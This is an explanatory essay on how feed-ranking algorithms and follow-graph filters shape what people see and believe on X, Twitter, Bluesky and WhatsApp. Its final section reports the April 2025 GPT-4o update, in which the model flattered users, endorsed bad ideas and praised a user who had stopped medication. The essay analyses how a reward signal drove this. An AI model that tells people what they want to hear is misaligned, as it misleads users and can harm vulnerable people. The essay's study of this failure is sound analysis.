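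The published code may already differ from the code X runs. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk announced two more changes in October 2026, so the published weights are best read as describing the system in August.

### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

The code shows which posts can reach a user, but measuring their effect on her requires an experiment. The most informative one so far is Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to the For you or the Following tab. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for an average of about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had mostly or always complied.

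Before the study, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for about half of the chronological users and one that switched it off for about half of the algorithmic users.

Switching it on changed several political views. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were:

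- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president

They were also 5.2 points less likely to cut down their use of X.

Each of these estimates is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump question, for instance, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. A study that asks about many topics will also find a few differences by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the policy and current-events questions into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (p = 0.004). A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. That is small for one person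 but could matter across a platform with tens of millions of American users. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on the same views, and none of the three listed above moved by more than about one point. A small sample can't easily explain this, since the group that began on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large as the other.

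The experiment had no significant effect in either direction on which party people identified with, affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt about their own party than the other) or life satisfaction. Guess and colleagues' Facebook trial had also found no effect on polarisation. The two studies agree quite well, because the Facebook trial only switched an algorithm off.

The researchers also offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers could then compare what the same person would have seen at the same time under both settings.

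| Content of the first 100 posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The algorithmic feed boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common in it, which reflects who took part and whom they followed. The fall in news posts was by far the largest political difference. Users who switched the algorithm on saw less than half as many posts from news organisations and more posts from activists.

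Like counts give a rough idea of how much more selective the algorithmic feed is. A few famous posts inflate the averages, so medians are a better comparison. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the algorithmic feed. This difference fits the hypothesis that the filter protected people by leaving the ranker few posts to choose from. But a ranker could also raise the median just by picking the most popular posts from the accounts a user already follows.

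### Why going back does not restore the old feed

Turning the algorithm on had an effect and turning it off had none, possibly because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The largest increase was for conservative political activists. Gauthier and colleagues found no increase for liberal accounts and no change in whether people followed news outlets.

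These follows also changed the chronological feed. The researchers compared what people would have seen in their chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm. The same comparison before the study showed no difference. The 60% is rough because the estimate is based on the minority who ran the extension, and its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

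This happens because the social-graph filter depends only on which accounts are in F(u), the user's chosen set, not on how they got there. Suppose the recommender shows a user a stranger's post and she follows the stranger. The stranger's account is added to F(u), so the same filter now lets everything that account posts into her Following tab.

Restricting the feed to followed accounts again after ten years of recommendations would not restore the filter's protection, because users found many of those accounts through the recommendations. Time alone won't fix this, since people seldom unfollow anyone, as Wei observed. The "who to follow" suggestions in X's feed also add recommended accounts to the list. Instagram's new followed-accounts feed for American teenagers will have the same limitation for anyone who has already used the recommended one.

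The new follows can reasonably be defended as users' own choices. If users want to keep reading a commentator they found through the algorithm, their changed lists reflect their wishes better than the old ones did. A platform that deleted all such follows to restore the earlier feed would remove much that people value. But this defence doesn't support the argument that opening a feed is safe because users can always switch back, since switching back restores the old rule without restoring their old lists.

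The evidence for persistence also has a gap, because no group in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from two groups. New users of the algorithm added accounts, and long-standing users who left it kept following the same accounts. The inference is plausible, and the small unfollowing rate supports it, but a direct test would track the first group for several months after switching the algorithm off.

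Self-selection is the more serious caveat, and the paper acknowledges it. Random assignment decided who switched, but participants had already chosen their starting feed. Anyone on the chronological feed in July 2023 had rejected the default. Those who did were on average older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off might therefore come from differences between the two groups rather than from a lasting effect of the algorithm.

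Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other's demographic make-up, and by checking whether the effects differed for algorithmic users who resembled chronological ones. The asymmetry remained in both tests. They still cannot rule out differences in traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Someone who changes a default may also react more strongly to unfamiliar posts. Such differences could undermine the explanation for the null result among algorithmic users, but not the finding that the algorithm changed the views of chronological users who switched to it, because that finding comes from comparing chronological users with one another.

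### A holdout that began in 2016

Twitter had a comparison without this problem. When it introduced its ranked home feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed as a holdout, so none of them had chosen it themselves. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at Twitter, used this group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*. It contained nearly two million daily active accounts, hundreds of times as many people as the 2023 experiment.

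A 2022 paper compared how far politicians' tweets reached in Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds in seven countries during 2020. In six of the seven, the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it raised the reach of Conservative politicians' tweets by 167% and that of Liberals' by 43%. The ranked feed did not favour the far left or far right over moderates. This was two years before Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the whole reason for the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found. The 2022 paper did not establish a cause either, but the ranker may have promoted whatever drew the most engagement.

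The holdout is especially useful for studying follow graphs because its members had built up their lists for years without a ranked feed. Comparing their opinions with everyone else's would have captured the full long-run effect of introducing the ranked feed, including the follows it produced. But Huszár and colleagues counted tweet impressions and did not survey anyone's views.

The ranked feed affected even this holdout group. Its members followed accounts that had become famous partly because the ranked feed promoted them to everyone else, and they saw tweets that their friends had found there and retweeted. A holdout of individuals therefore can't show what Twitter would have been like if nobody had a ranked feed, and the full effect of ranking could be larger than the measured one.

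### What users thought of the posts

In a third study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues collected tweets from the two feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They showed each user tweets from both feeds and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Among political tweets, 62% of those from the algorithmic feed expressed anger, compared with 52% of those from the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political tweets, which they said made them feel worse about the other side. We would expect this result from an engagement score that counts delighted and furious replies equally.

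The finding and the null result on polarisation can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Milli and colleagues recorded immediate reactions to particular tweets, while the 2023 experiment measured general feelings about the parties after seven weeks. A person can find twenty tweets irritating and still feel the same about the other party seven weeks later, especially if her view of it was already low.

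Milli and colleagues also tried a different objective. They pooled the tweets collected for each user and selected the ones the user had said she wanted to see. The resulting feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side than the algorithm's feed. It also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Because both feeds drew on the same set of tweets, the ranker's objective must have caused at least part of the anger in the original feed, and better filtering of candidates would not have removed that part.

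### How much comes from the lost filter

All three comparisons changed two things together. The chronological feeds had the filter and no engagement ranker, and the algorithmic feeds had a ranker and no filter. To separate the two changes, one needs a third feed that ranks posts from followed accounts only. If the letters stand for some measured outcome, such as the share of angry posts, under

- A: followed accounts, newest first
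- B: followed accounts, ranked
- C: followed accounts and strangers, ranked

then the total difference splits into two steps:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

B − A is the effect of ranking, and C − B is the effect of removing the filter from a feed that is already ranked. The studies of X estimate C − A. The 2020 Facebook trial came close to testing B − A, since its feeds contained few recommended posts. Nobody has published a large randomised estimate of C − B for any major platform.

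Subtracting the Facebook result from the X result would not fill the gap, because the two trials took place on different services, three years apart, with different questions. The effect of a ranker may also depend on how many posts it has to choose from. If so, how much of the total effect is due to each step depends on the order in which a company takes them.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, by Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara, gets closer by looking only at posts from outside the follow graph. The researchers ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election and recorded each account's For you feed. About half the posts came from accounts that the test accounts did not follow, the same proportion Twitter had reported in 2023.

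These out-of-network posts came disproportionately from a small number of very popular accounts. Left- and right-leaning test accounts both received extra posts from their own side and fewer from the other. New accounts, for which the system had little data, received a default feed that leaned right.

The new accounts provide the clearest evidence about the filter. They followed almost nobody, so their feeds would have been almost empty under the old rule, and recommendation supplied nearly everything they showed. The rightward lean in these feeds can't have come from the accounts' follow lists. It may have come from the mix of posts on X that autumn, since a system that picks popular posts from a right-leaning supply will produce a right-leaning feed without favouring either side.

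The result is harder to apply to established accounts. People mostly follow accounts they agree with, so a ranked feed of followed accounts would also have leaned towards their own side. The audit did not include such a feed, so it shows which posts the filter would have excluded but not what the ranker would have put in their place. The test accounts also had no opinions to change and no habits beyond the ones the researchers gave them.

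Another result suggests that ranking can have an effect even when the supply of posts stays the same. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment in which a browser extension took posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party and moved them up or down within X's algorithmic feed. This changed how participants felt about the other party. The extension reranked posts that X had already selected, including posts from strangers, so the experiment does not show how often hostile or anti-democratic posts would appear in a feed with the filter.

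The evidence does not establish what share of the effects on X came from losing the filter. The share is unlikely to be negligible, because restoring the filter would remove about half the feed. The changes in whom people follow also suggest this, since people can follow only accounts they have come across, and strangers' posts are an obvious way to find them. However, Milli and colleagues showed by re-sorting posts that changing the objective alone can remove some of the anger.

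X may now have the missing feed. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reports that X has used Grok to sort the Following tab by predicted engagement since November 2025, and that users can still choose chronological order. If so, the app offers A, B and C, and researchers could randomly assign people to B or C. They would need participants with similar follow lists, or enough participants for the differences to average out, and a record of whom each person followed at the start.

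### A change of opinion and a harm

The attitude shifts on X are the best evidence that a feed's design can affect what people believe, but they alone do not show that anyone was harmed. Someone who comes to see crime as more important may be mistaken or may have learned something. The survey questions measured which way opinions moved, and most of them, such as which issues deserve priority, have no correct answer. The case for calling the shift a harm would be no stronger or weaker if the feed had moved people equally far to the left.

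The chronological feed is skewed too, because it gives the most space to the accounts that post most often, which on X include many news organisations. Whether the loss of news posts under the algorithm was harmful depends on how accurate they were compared with the activists' posts that replaced them, and the study did not measure the accuracy of either.

A case for harm needs a further premise. One is that people came to hold false beliefs, which researchers could test with factual questions. A second is that whoever sets the ranker's weights can shift the political views of people who never asked for this, which may be objectionable whichever way the views move and even if nobody ends up with a false belief. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. A third is that people get posts they would rather not see. Milli and colleagues have some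 direct evidence for this, but their participants' complaint was modest and applied to political tweets, not the whole feed.

Some of these premises fit the social-graph filter better than others. The filter limited the owner's power over what people see. The owner could still reorder posts, but could not give a favoured account a large audience among people who had never followed it. X's 0.75 multiplier is a much weaker limit because the company can change the number at any time. The filter did little to ensure accuracy, since Facebook's chronological feeds contained untrustworthy sources.

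## Networks that kept the follow graph

The experiments on X changed the ranker and the filter together, so their results don't show the effect of the filter alone. Another way to assess it is to look at networks that kept the filter. If false rumours, echo chambers and runaway popularity also appear there, the filter may have given little or no protection.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because harm in a network with the filter shows only that the filter was not enough. People also die in cars with seat belts, but that does not make seat belts useless. Finding out whether the filter reduced harm requires comparing the network with a similar one that lacks it. Of the cases below, only the simulations allow that comparison.

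### How far attention strays on Bluesky

Bluesky, a microblogging service much like early Twitter, opens by default on posts from followed accounts, newest first. Users can switch to other feeds, but relatively few seem to. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) measures how often people still engage with accounts they don't follow. The study covers 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes by 1.1 million users between February and September 2023, sorted by how the user was connected to the post.

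| Connection at the time | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| The user already followed the author | 62.3% |
| An account the user followed had reposted or quoted the post | 12.2% |
| Someone the user followed also followed the author | 18.3% |
| None of these | 7.2% |

The first two rows, 74.5% of the total, are posts that the social-graph filter would have let through. The data do not record how the remaining quarter reached people, perhaps through search or an optional feed. So even where the filter is the default, people get around it fairly often. Among users with at least ten interactions with posts the filter would have blocked, 23% accounted for 74% of those interactions.

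Most interactions (80.6%) were still with authors no more than two follows away. If the same users had been linked at random, each with about as many followers and follows as before, the figure would have been 22.4%. The default feed probably explains part of this gap, but people may also prefer posts from their own circles wherever they find them.

The figures measure how tightly the filter limits people, but not harm, because Failla and colleagues did not examine the content of the posts. They also counted only interactions, so their data omit posts that people read and scrolled past.

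### A platform of simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, make the most direct argument that the follow graph is itself the problem. They simulated a small platform with 500 artificial users. Each user was the language model GPT-4o-mini role-playing a person from an American election survey, with that person's age, religion, party and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

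The agents sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index,

(cross-party follows − same-party follows) ÷ all follows

which runs from −1 to 1. It averaged −0.84, meaning that about 92% of follows stayed within a party. Influence was concentrated too. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11.

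Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms", but their design included a simple popularity recommender. Each timeline held five posts from accounts the agent followed and five heavily reposted posts from strangers, and no version of the platform applied the social-graph filter.

They then tried six proposed reforms. The first four changed only the strangers' half. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one user has them all.

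| Reform | Main effects |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | Concentration of followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but partisanship and influence became more closely linked |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Concentration fell by less |
| Favour posts from the other party | Almost none |
| Favour empathetic, well-reasoned posts | E–I index moved from −0.84 to −0.74 and partisans lost much of their advantage, but attention became more concentrated |
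| Hide follower and repost counts | Agents followed and reposted a little more |
| Hide user biographies | Almost none |

The first reform stopped ranking strangers' posts by popularity, and the most-followed agent then had 56 followers instead of about 203. Much of the concentration of followers therefore came from the recommender, which undercuts the claim about algorithms. Partisan sorting stayed about as strong after the reform, so it did not come from the recommender.

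### Do simulated users behave like people?

The partisan sorting may come from the language models. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) asked six models to choose friends for 50 invented Americans. (Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people.) A 2016 study they cite found that cross-party ties on Twitter were 47% rarer than chance would produce. In the networks made by GPT-3.5 Turbo, their main model, such ties were 66% or 82% rarer, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o, the larger version of the model that Larooij and Törnberg used, made no cross-party ties.

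The Twitter figures give an E–I index of roughly −0.5, compared with −0.84 in the simulation. Real people do sort themselves by party, but GPT-4o-mini may well exaggerate how much. Larooij and Törnberg got similar results from two other language models, but this offers limited reassurance because every model that Chang and colleagues tested had the same bias.

*From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers, describes the opposite bias, in which simulated discussions often drift towards consensus when real platforms would stay divided. The direction of the error seems to depend on whether the agents are choosing friends or holding a conversation.

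Small details of the set-up can also change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Reformatting a character description from a paragraph to a bulleted list cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with one model and by about one point with another.

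Ye and colleagues' second test is closer to the social-graph filter than anything in Larooij and Törnberg's study, because its 100 agents saw posts only from their direct neighbours in a fixed network. The agents disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI. When the starting network was only slightly like-minded, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side. In two networks that were a little more like-minded, the figure was 54%. Ye and colleagues treat this dependence on the starting network as real, not as a flaw in the simulation. A feed of followed accounts can become an echo chamber, depending on whom people followed to begin with.

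Some evidence supports using simulated users. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added verified news posts to the feeds of nearly 14,000 agents, also running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents engaged with more news, as people had in a comparable human study, and the gain per added post was similar. But this is a single result about reading news, and it gives little reason to trust the same model to simulate how people choose friends.

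### The same ranker with and without the graph

In two simulations from 2026, the agents follow simple rules instead of running on language models. These simulations are less lifelike, but they can change the filter without changing the ranker.

In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 users whose feeds each held up to ten posts. In one version, modelled on Twitter, a post went to its author's followers and spread further only if those followers reshared it. In another, modelled on TikTok, every post went to everyone. The researchers ran each version with the newest posts first and then with the most reshared posts first. Every post had a quality score between −1 and 1.

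| Who can receive a post | Order | Posts that anyone saw | Average quality of what users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | Newest first | 7.5% | 0.42 |
| Followers | Most reshared first | 3.5% | 0.48 |
| Everyone | Newest first | 16.9% | 0.38 |
| Everyone | Most reshared first | 0.2% | 0.03 |

These rows can show the separate effects of the ranker and the filter, which are missing for X. Adding the ranker to a feed with the filter raised quality by 0.06. Removing the filter from the ranked feed then lowered it by 0.45. Removing the filter from the unranked feed lowered it by only 0.04, so almost all the damage came from combining the ranker with the removal of the filter. A study that changed only the ranker on a network with the filter, as the 2020 Facebook trial very nearly did, would have missed this damage.

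When all posts compete in one pool, a few early ones collect reshares, fill everybody's feed and keep later posts out. The quality of those early posts is a matter of luck, and average quality ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across ten runs. With the filter, thousands of separate feeds hold different posts, so no early post can fill them all.

Saeed and colleagues assume that posts never expire, which helps early winners stay on top. More seriously, they assume that agents reshare a post only if its quality is above a personal threshold, so every step through the follow graph removes some bad posts. But Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. The small gain in quality from ranking within the graph is therefore doubtful, though the lottery doesn't depend on the resharing assumption.

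*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its 1,000 agents react to posts at random, and posts expire after three days. Ranking all posts by popularity still produced a lottery, in which only 1.8% of eligible posts ever appeared in a feed and half of the authors were never seen. When the ranker had to fill 60% of each feed from followed accounts, 74.5% of posts and every author appeared in at least one feed. This rule is weaker than the social-graph filter because strangers still supplied 40% of the feed.

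Collaborative filtering, which recommends posts liked by users with similar histories, did better with no follow graph at all, showing 99.7% of posts to at least one user. Morini and colleagues warn against expecting this from real systems, where likes already cluster on popular posts. But the result does show that a large pool of candidates does not cause the collapse on its own; the ranker also has to reward popularity. Platforms like X predict what each user will engage with, so they should fall somewhere between collaborative filtering and ranking by popularity.

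These results conflict less with Larooij and Törnberg's than they seem to, because the follow graph can both surround people with others who agree with them and stop a single post from taking over the whole network. Whether it counts as protection depends partly on which problem one is worried about.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp chats have no ranked feed. A message reaches people only when someone sends it to them or to a group they belong to. False rumours have still spread there, and in 2018 mobs in India killed people whom rumours on WhatsApp had described as child kidnappers.

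That year the company began to limit forwarding, eventually to five chats at a time. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. NDTV gave the threshold as five or more forwards.

In *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private*, WhatsApp (2020) explained that it had introduced the new limit because forwarding had increased sharply, which it thought "can contribute to the spread of misinformation". It reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwards worldwide by 25%. Within weeks of the new limit, according to 9to5Google (2020), the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. Anyone could still forward a message again to a second chat, so a few extra taps seem to have put many people off.

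Both figures come from WhatsApp, without a comparison group, and the second covers a few unusual weeks. They also count messages of every kind. Because WhatsApp cannot read encrypted chats, it could not check whether false messages fell by more than useful ones. The company acknowledged that people also forward helpful information, jokes and prayers.

Fewer forwards need not stop a rumour. Suppose that a fraction q of the people who see a message forward it, each to k chats, and that each chat has n new readers. Every reader then produces on average

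R = q · k · n

further readers, and the message keeps spreading as long as R is above 1. If 2% of readers forward it to five individual friends, R is 0.1 and the rumour soon dies. If they forward it to five groups of 100 people, R is 10. Cutting five groups to one brings R down to 2, which slows the rumour without ending it.

A more careful model produced a similar result for the five-chat limit. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) applied epidemic modeling to data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit could considerably delay a message's spread, but it could not block highly viral messages. The delay still has some value because it gives fact-checkers time to respond.

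Relying on personal contacts had not contained the rumours, so WhatsApp limited forwarding and published its reason. A later engineer who wanted to increase forwarding would know what the limit was for, whereas nobody had written down the purpose of the social-graph filter.

### The four protections again

WhatsApp is evidence against the idea that choosing the source protects people. Many recipients had the sender's number in their phones, and a rumour from a cousin may be more persuasive than one from a stranger. Facebook's chronological feed is also evidence against it, because it showed people more untrustworthy posts from accounts they had chosen. Neither case shows that strangers would have sent anything better, so choosing the source may still offer some protection.

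WhatsApp rumours needed many people to pass them on, and some still reached huge audiences. The protection against wide reach therefore seems to depend on how much effort each share takes, not only on how many people must share a post. One-tap resharing had removed most of that effort from Facebook and Twitter long before their feeds included posts from strangers, so there may have been little of this protection left to lose.

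A small choice of posts performs best in both rule-based simulations, at least for rankers that reward popularity. The simulations measure how widely attention spreads and how good the posts are on an invented scale, but they don't model anger or abuse.

None of these cases tests whether authors behaved better in front of people who knew them. The simulated agents had no colleagues to be embarrassed in front of, and a forwarded WhatsApp message doesn't name its author. A researcher could test this by randomly telling some users that a post will go only to their friends and others that it may go to strangers, then comparing what they write.

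### What the filter cost

The filter also made it harder for authors without an audience to be seen. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, ranking by popularity within the follow graph gave almost no extra exposure to authors with fewer than 30 connections and a great deal to the best-connected. Attention was about as unequal between authors as when popularity ranking searched all posts (a Gini coefficient of 0.72 against 0.73), but the follow graph gave the advantage to people who were already well connected.

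The Bluesky data suggest that newcomers build an audience slowly. When users first engaged with an unfollowed author who was two follows away, they followed that author within 30 days in 11.9% of cases, compared with 3.3% for more distant authors. Differences in how active or well connected the users were did not explain the gap. A newcomer who isn't followed by anyone the user follows is in the more distant group, so even a popular first post may win few lasting readers. Opening the feed to authors outside the follow graph may not solve this, since ranking by popularity without the graph left half of the simulated authors with no readers.

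The other drawback was that users kept hearing the same views. Political scientists measure this with an isolation index, which is the share of conservatives among conservatives' contacts minus the share among liberals' contacts. Chang and colleagues cite an index of 0.40 for Twitter, compared with 0.19 for neighbourhoods, 0.24 for families and 0.39 for the people with whom Americans discuss politics. The Twitter figure may be too high, because it comes from users who followed politicians. Even so, a feed restricted to such a network would show people less disagreement than they meet in their families.

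Recommendations can reduce political uniformity in a network. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) cites a study which found that accounts that had followed Twitter's "Who to follow" suggestions had less politically uniform networks than those built on social endorsement. Those suggestions were for accounts, however, and ranking individual posts for engagement can have the opposite effect. In the 2024 audit of X, the posts that test accounts received from strangers leaned towards each account's own political side.

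## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

Facebook and X changed which posts their rankers could choose from, but a chatbot writes its own text. Many of the limits on that text come from training, and engineers can weaken a limit by changing what the training rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, agreed with their bad ideas and encouraged rash decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what it thought had gone wrong.

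### How several rewards become one

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and receives a reward based on a rating of each answer.

Each rating combines several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI has not given its formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum like a feed ranker's:

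R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal's score for an answer, and each w is that signal's weight. A ranker can only pick from existing posts, whereas training changes the model, which gradually learns to write whatever scores well.

Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which answer wins. Adding a new signal therefore reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if nobody changes their weights.

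The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal r₁ scores the quality of the advice and always has a weight of 1. The second signal r₂ scores how likely it is that the user will give a thumbs-up.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Total if w₂ = 0.2 | Total if w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
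| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

The primary signal favours the frank answer by 0.3, while the thumbs signal favours the flattering one by 0.5. The frank answer wins until w₂, the weight on the thumbs signal, passes 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the flattering answer wins when the two signals count equally.

Changes that seem harmless on their own can cross such a threshold together. Suppose w₂ starts at zero and three teams each propose a change that favours agreeable answers as much as adding 0.25 to w₂ would. The frank answer still wins with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the effective weight is 0.75 and the flattering answer wins. Real training involves many prompts with different thresholds, so the shift would be more gradual.

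### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had probably weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company did not disclose how it weighted the reward signals or explain what the primary one measured.

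The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of sycophantic replies. The model told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Another said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

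Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

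The reward signals may not fully explain the update's sycophancy. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In its longer account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix.

### Why review let it through

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Offline evaluations, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and a few high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small group of ordinary users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the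 testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just begun using the thumbs ratings as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would score well in both training and the test for the same reason.

Staff may also have understood the problem better than OpenAI's account suggests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. Three employees said the team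 responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But the company's version implies that testers sensed a problem they had not identified, while the newspaper's implies that they identified it and managers launched the model anyway. Some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but several employees agreed on the main points, and OpenAI has an interest in the milder version.

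The lack of a sycophancy test is also hard to excuse on technical grounds. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used.

### A stated goal with an unrecorded safeguard

The case only partly fits the definition of an unstated constraint, a limit that prevents harm but that no objective, rule or test records as protection. OpenAI's Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", so the goal was on record. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had recorded that much of its enforcement came from the primary reward signal, or how much opposing reward that signal could withstand. An engineer who had read the Model Spec would have known that flattery was unwelcome, but not that a new thumbs signal might increase it.

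This safeguard was also a matter of degree, like X's 25% discount on strangers' posts. Other rewards could outweigh OpenAI's primary signal without changing it.

The signal may not have worked well before April either. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. One of those was the late-March version, GG, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. A company can restore an old model exactly, while X's users cannot do the same with their old follow lists, but the model OpenAI restored already had a milder form of the problem.

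The evidence that sycophancy harms people is reasonably good, though little of it concerns this update. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. But HH was available for only a few days and the cases have no comparison group, so they can't show what HH caused. Experiments provide better evidence that sycophancy causes harm. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic models misled novices who were solving problems and made people more overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes.

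### Did user feedback cause it?

OpenAI's explanation matches a common view among researchers that models become sycophantic because people prefer agreeable answers and training on those preferences rewards agreeing. Yang and colleagues tested this view on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used one benchmark to challenge the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, another to ask for the models' opinions after a user had stated one, and a third to ask for personal advice.

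After fine-tuning on example answers but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame for sycophancy than users' preferences.

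The models were small, and their preference data came from prepared sets of answers, not from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The study therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of a sudden change in one model, and it may help explain it. If a model has already learned a strong tendency to flatter from its earlier training, weakening a reward signal that restrains this tendency could make the model flatter more, even if the thumbs ratings didn't teach it to.

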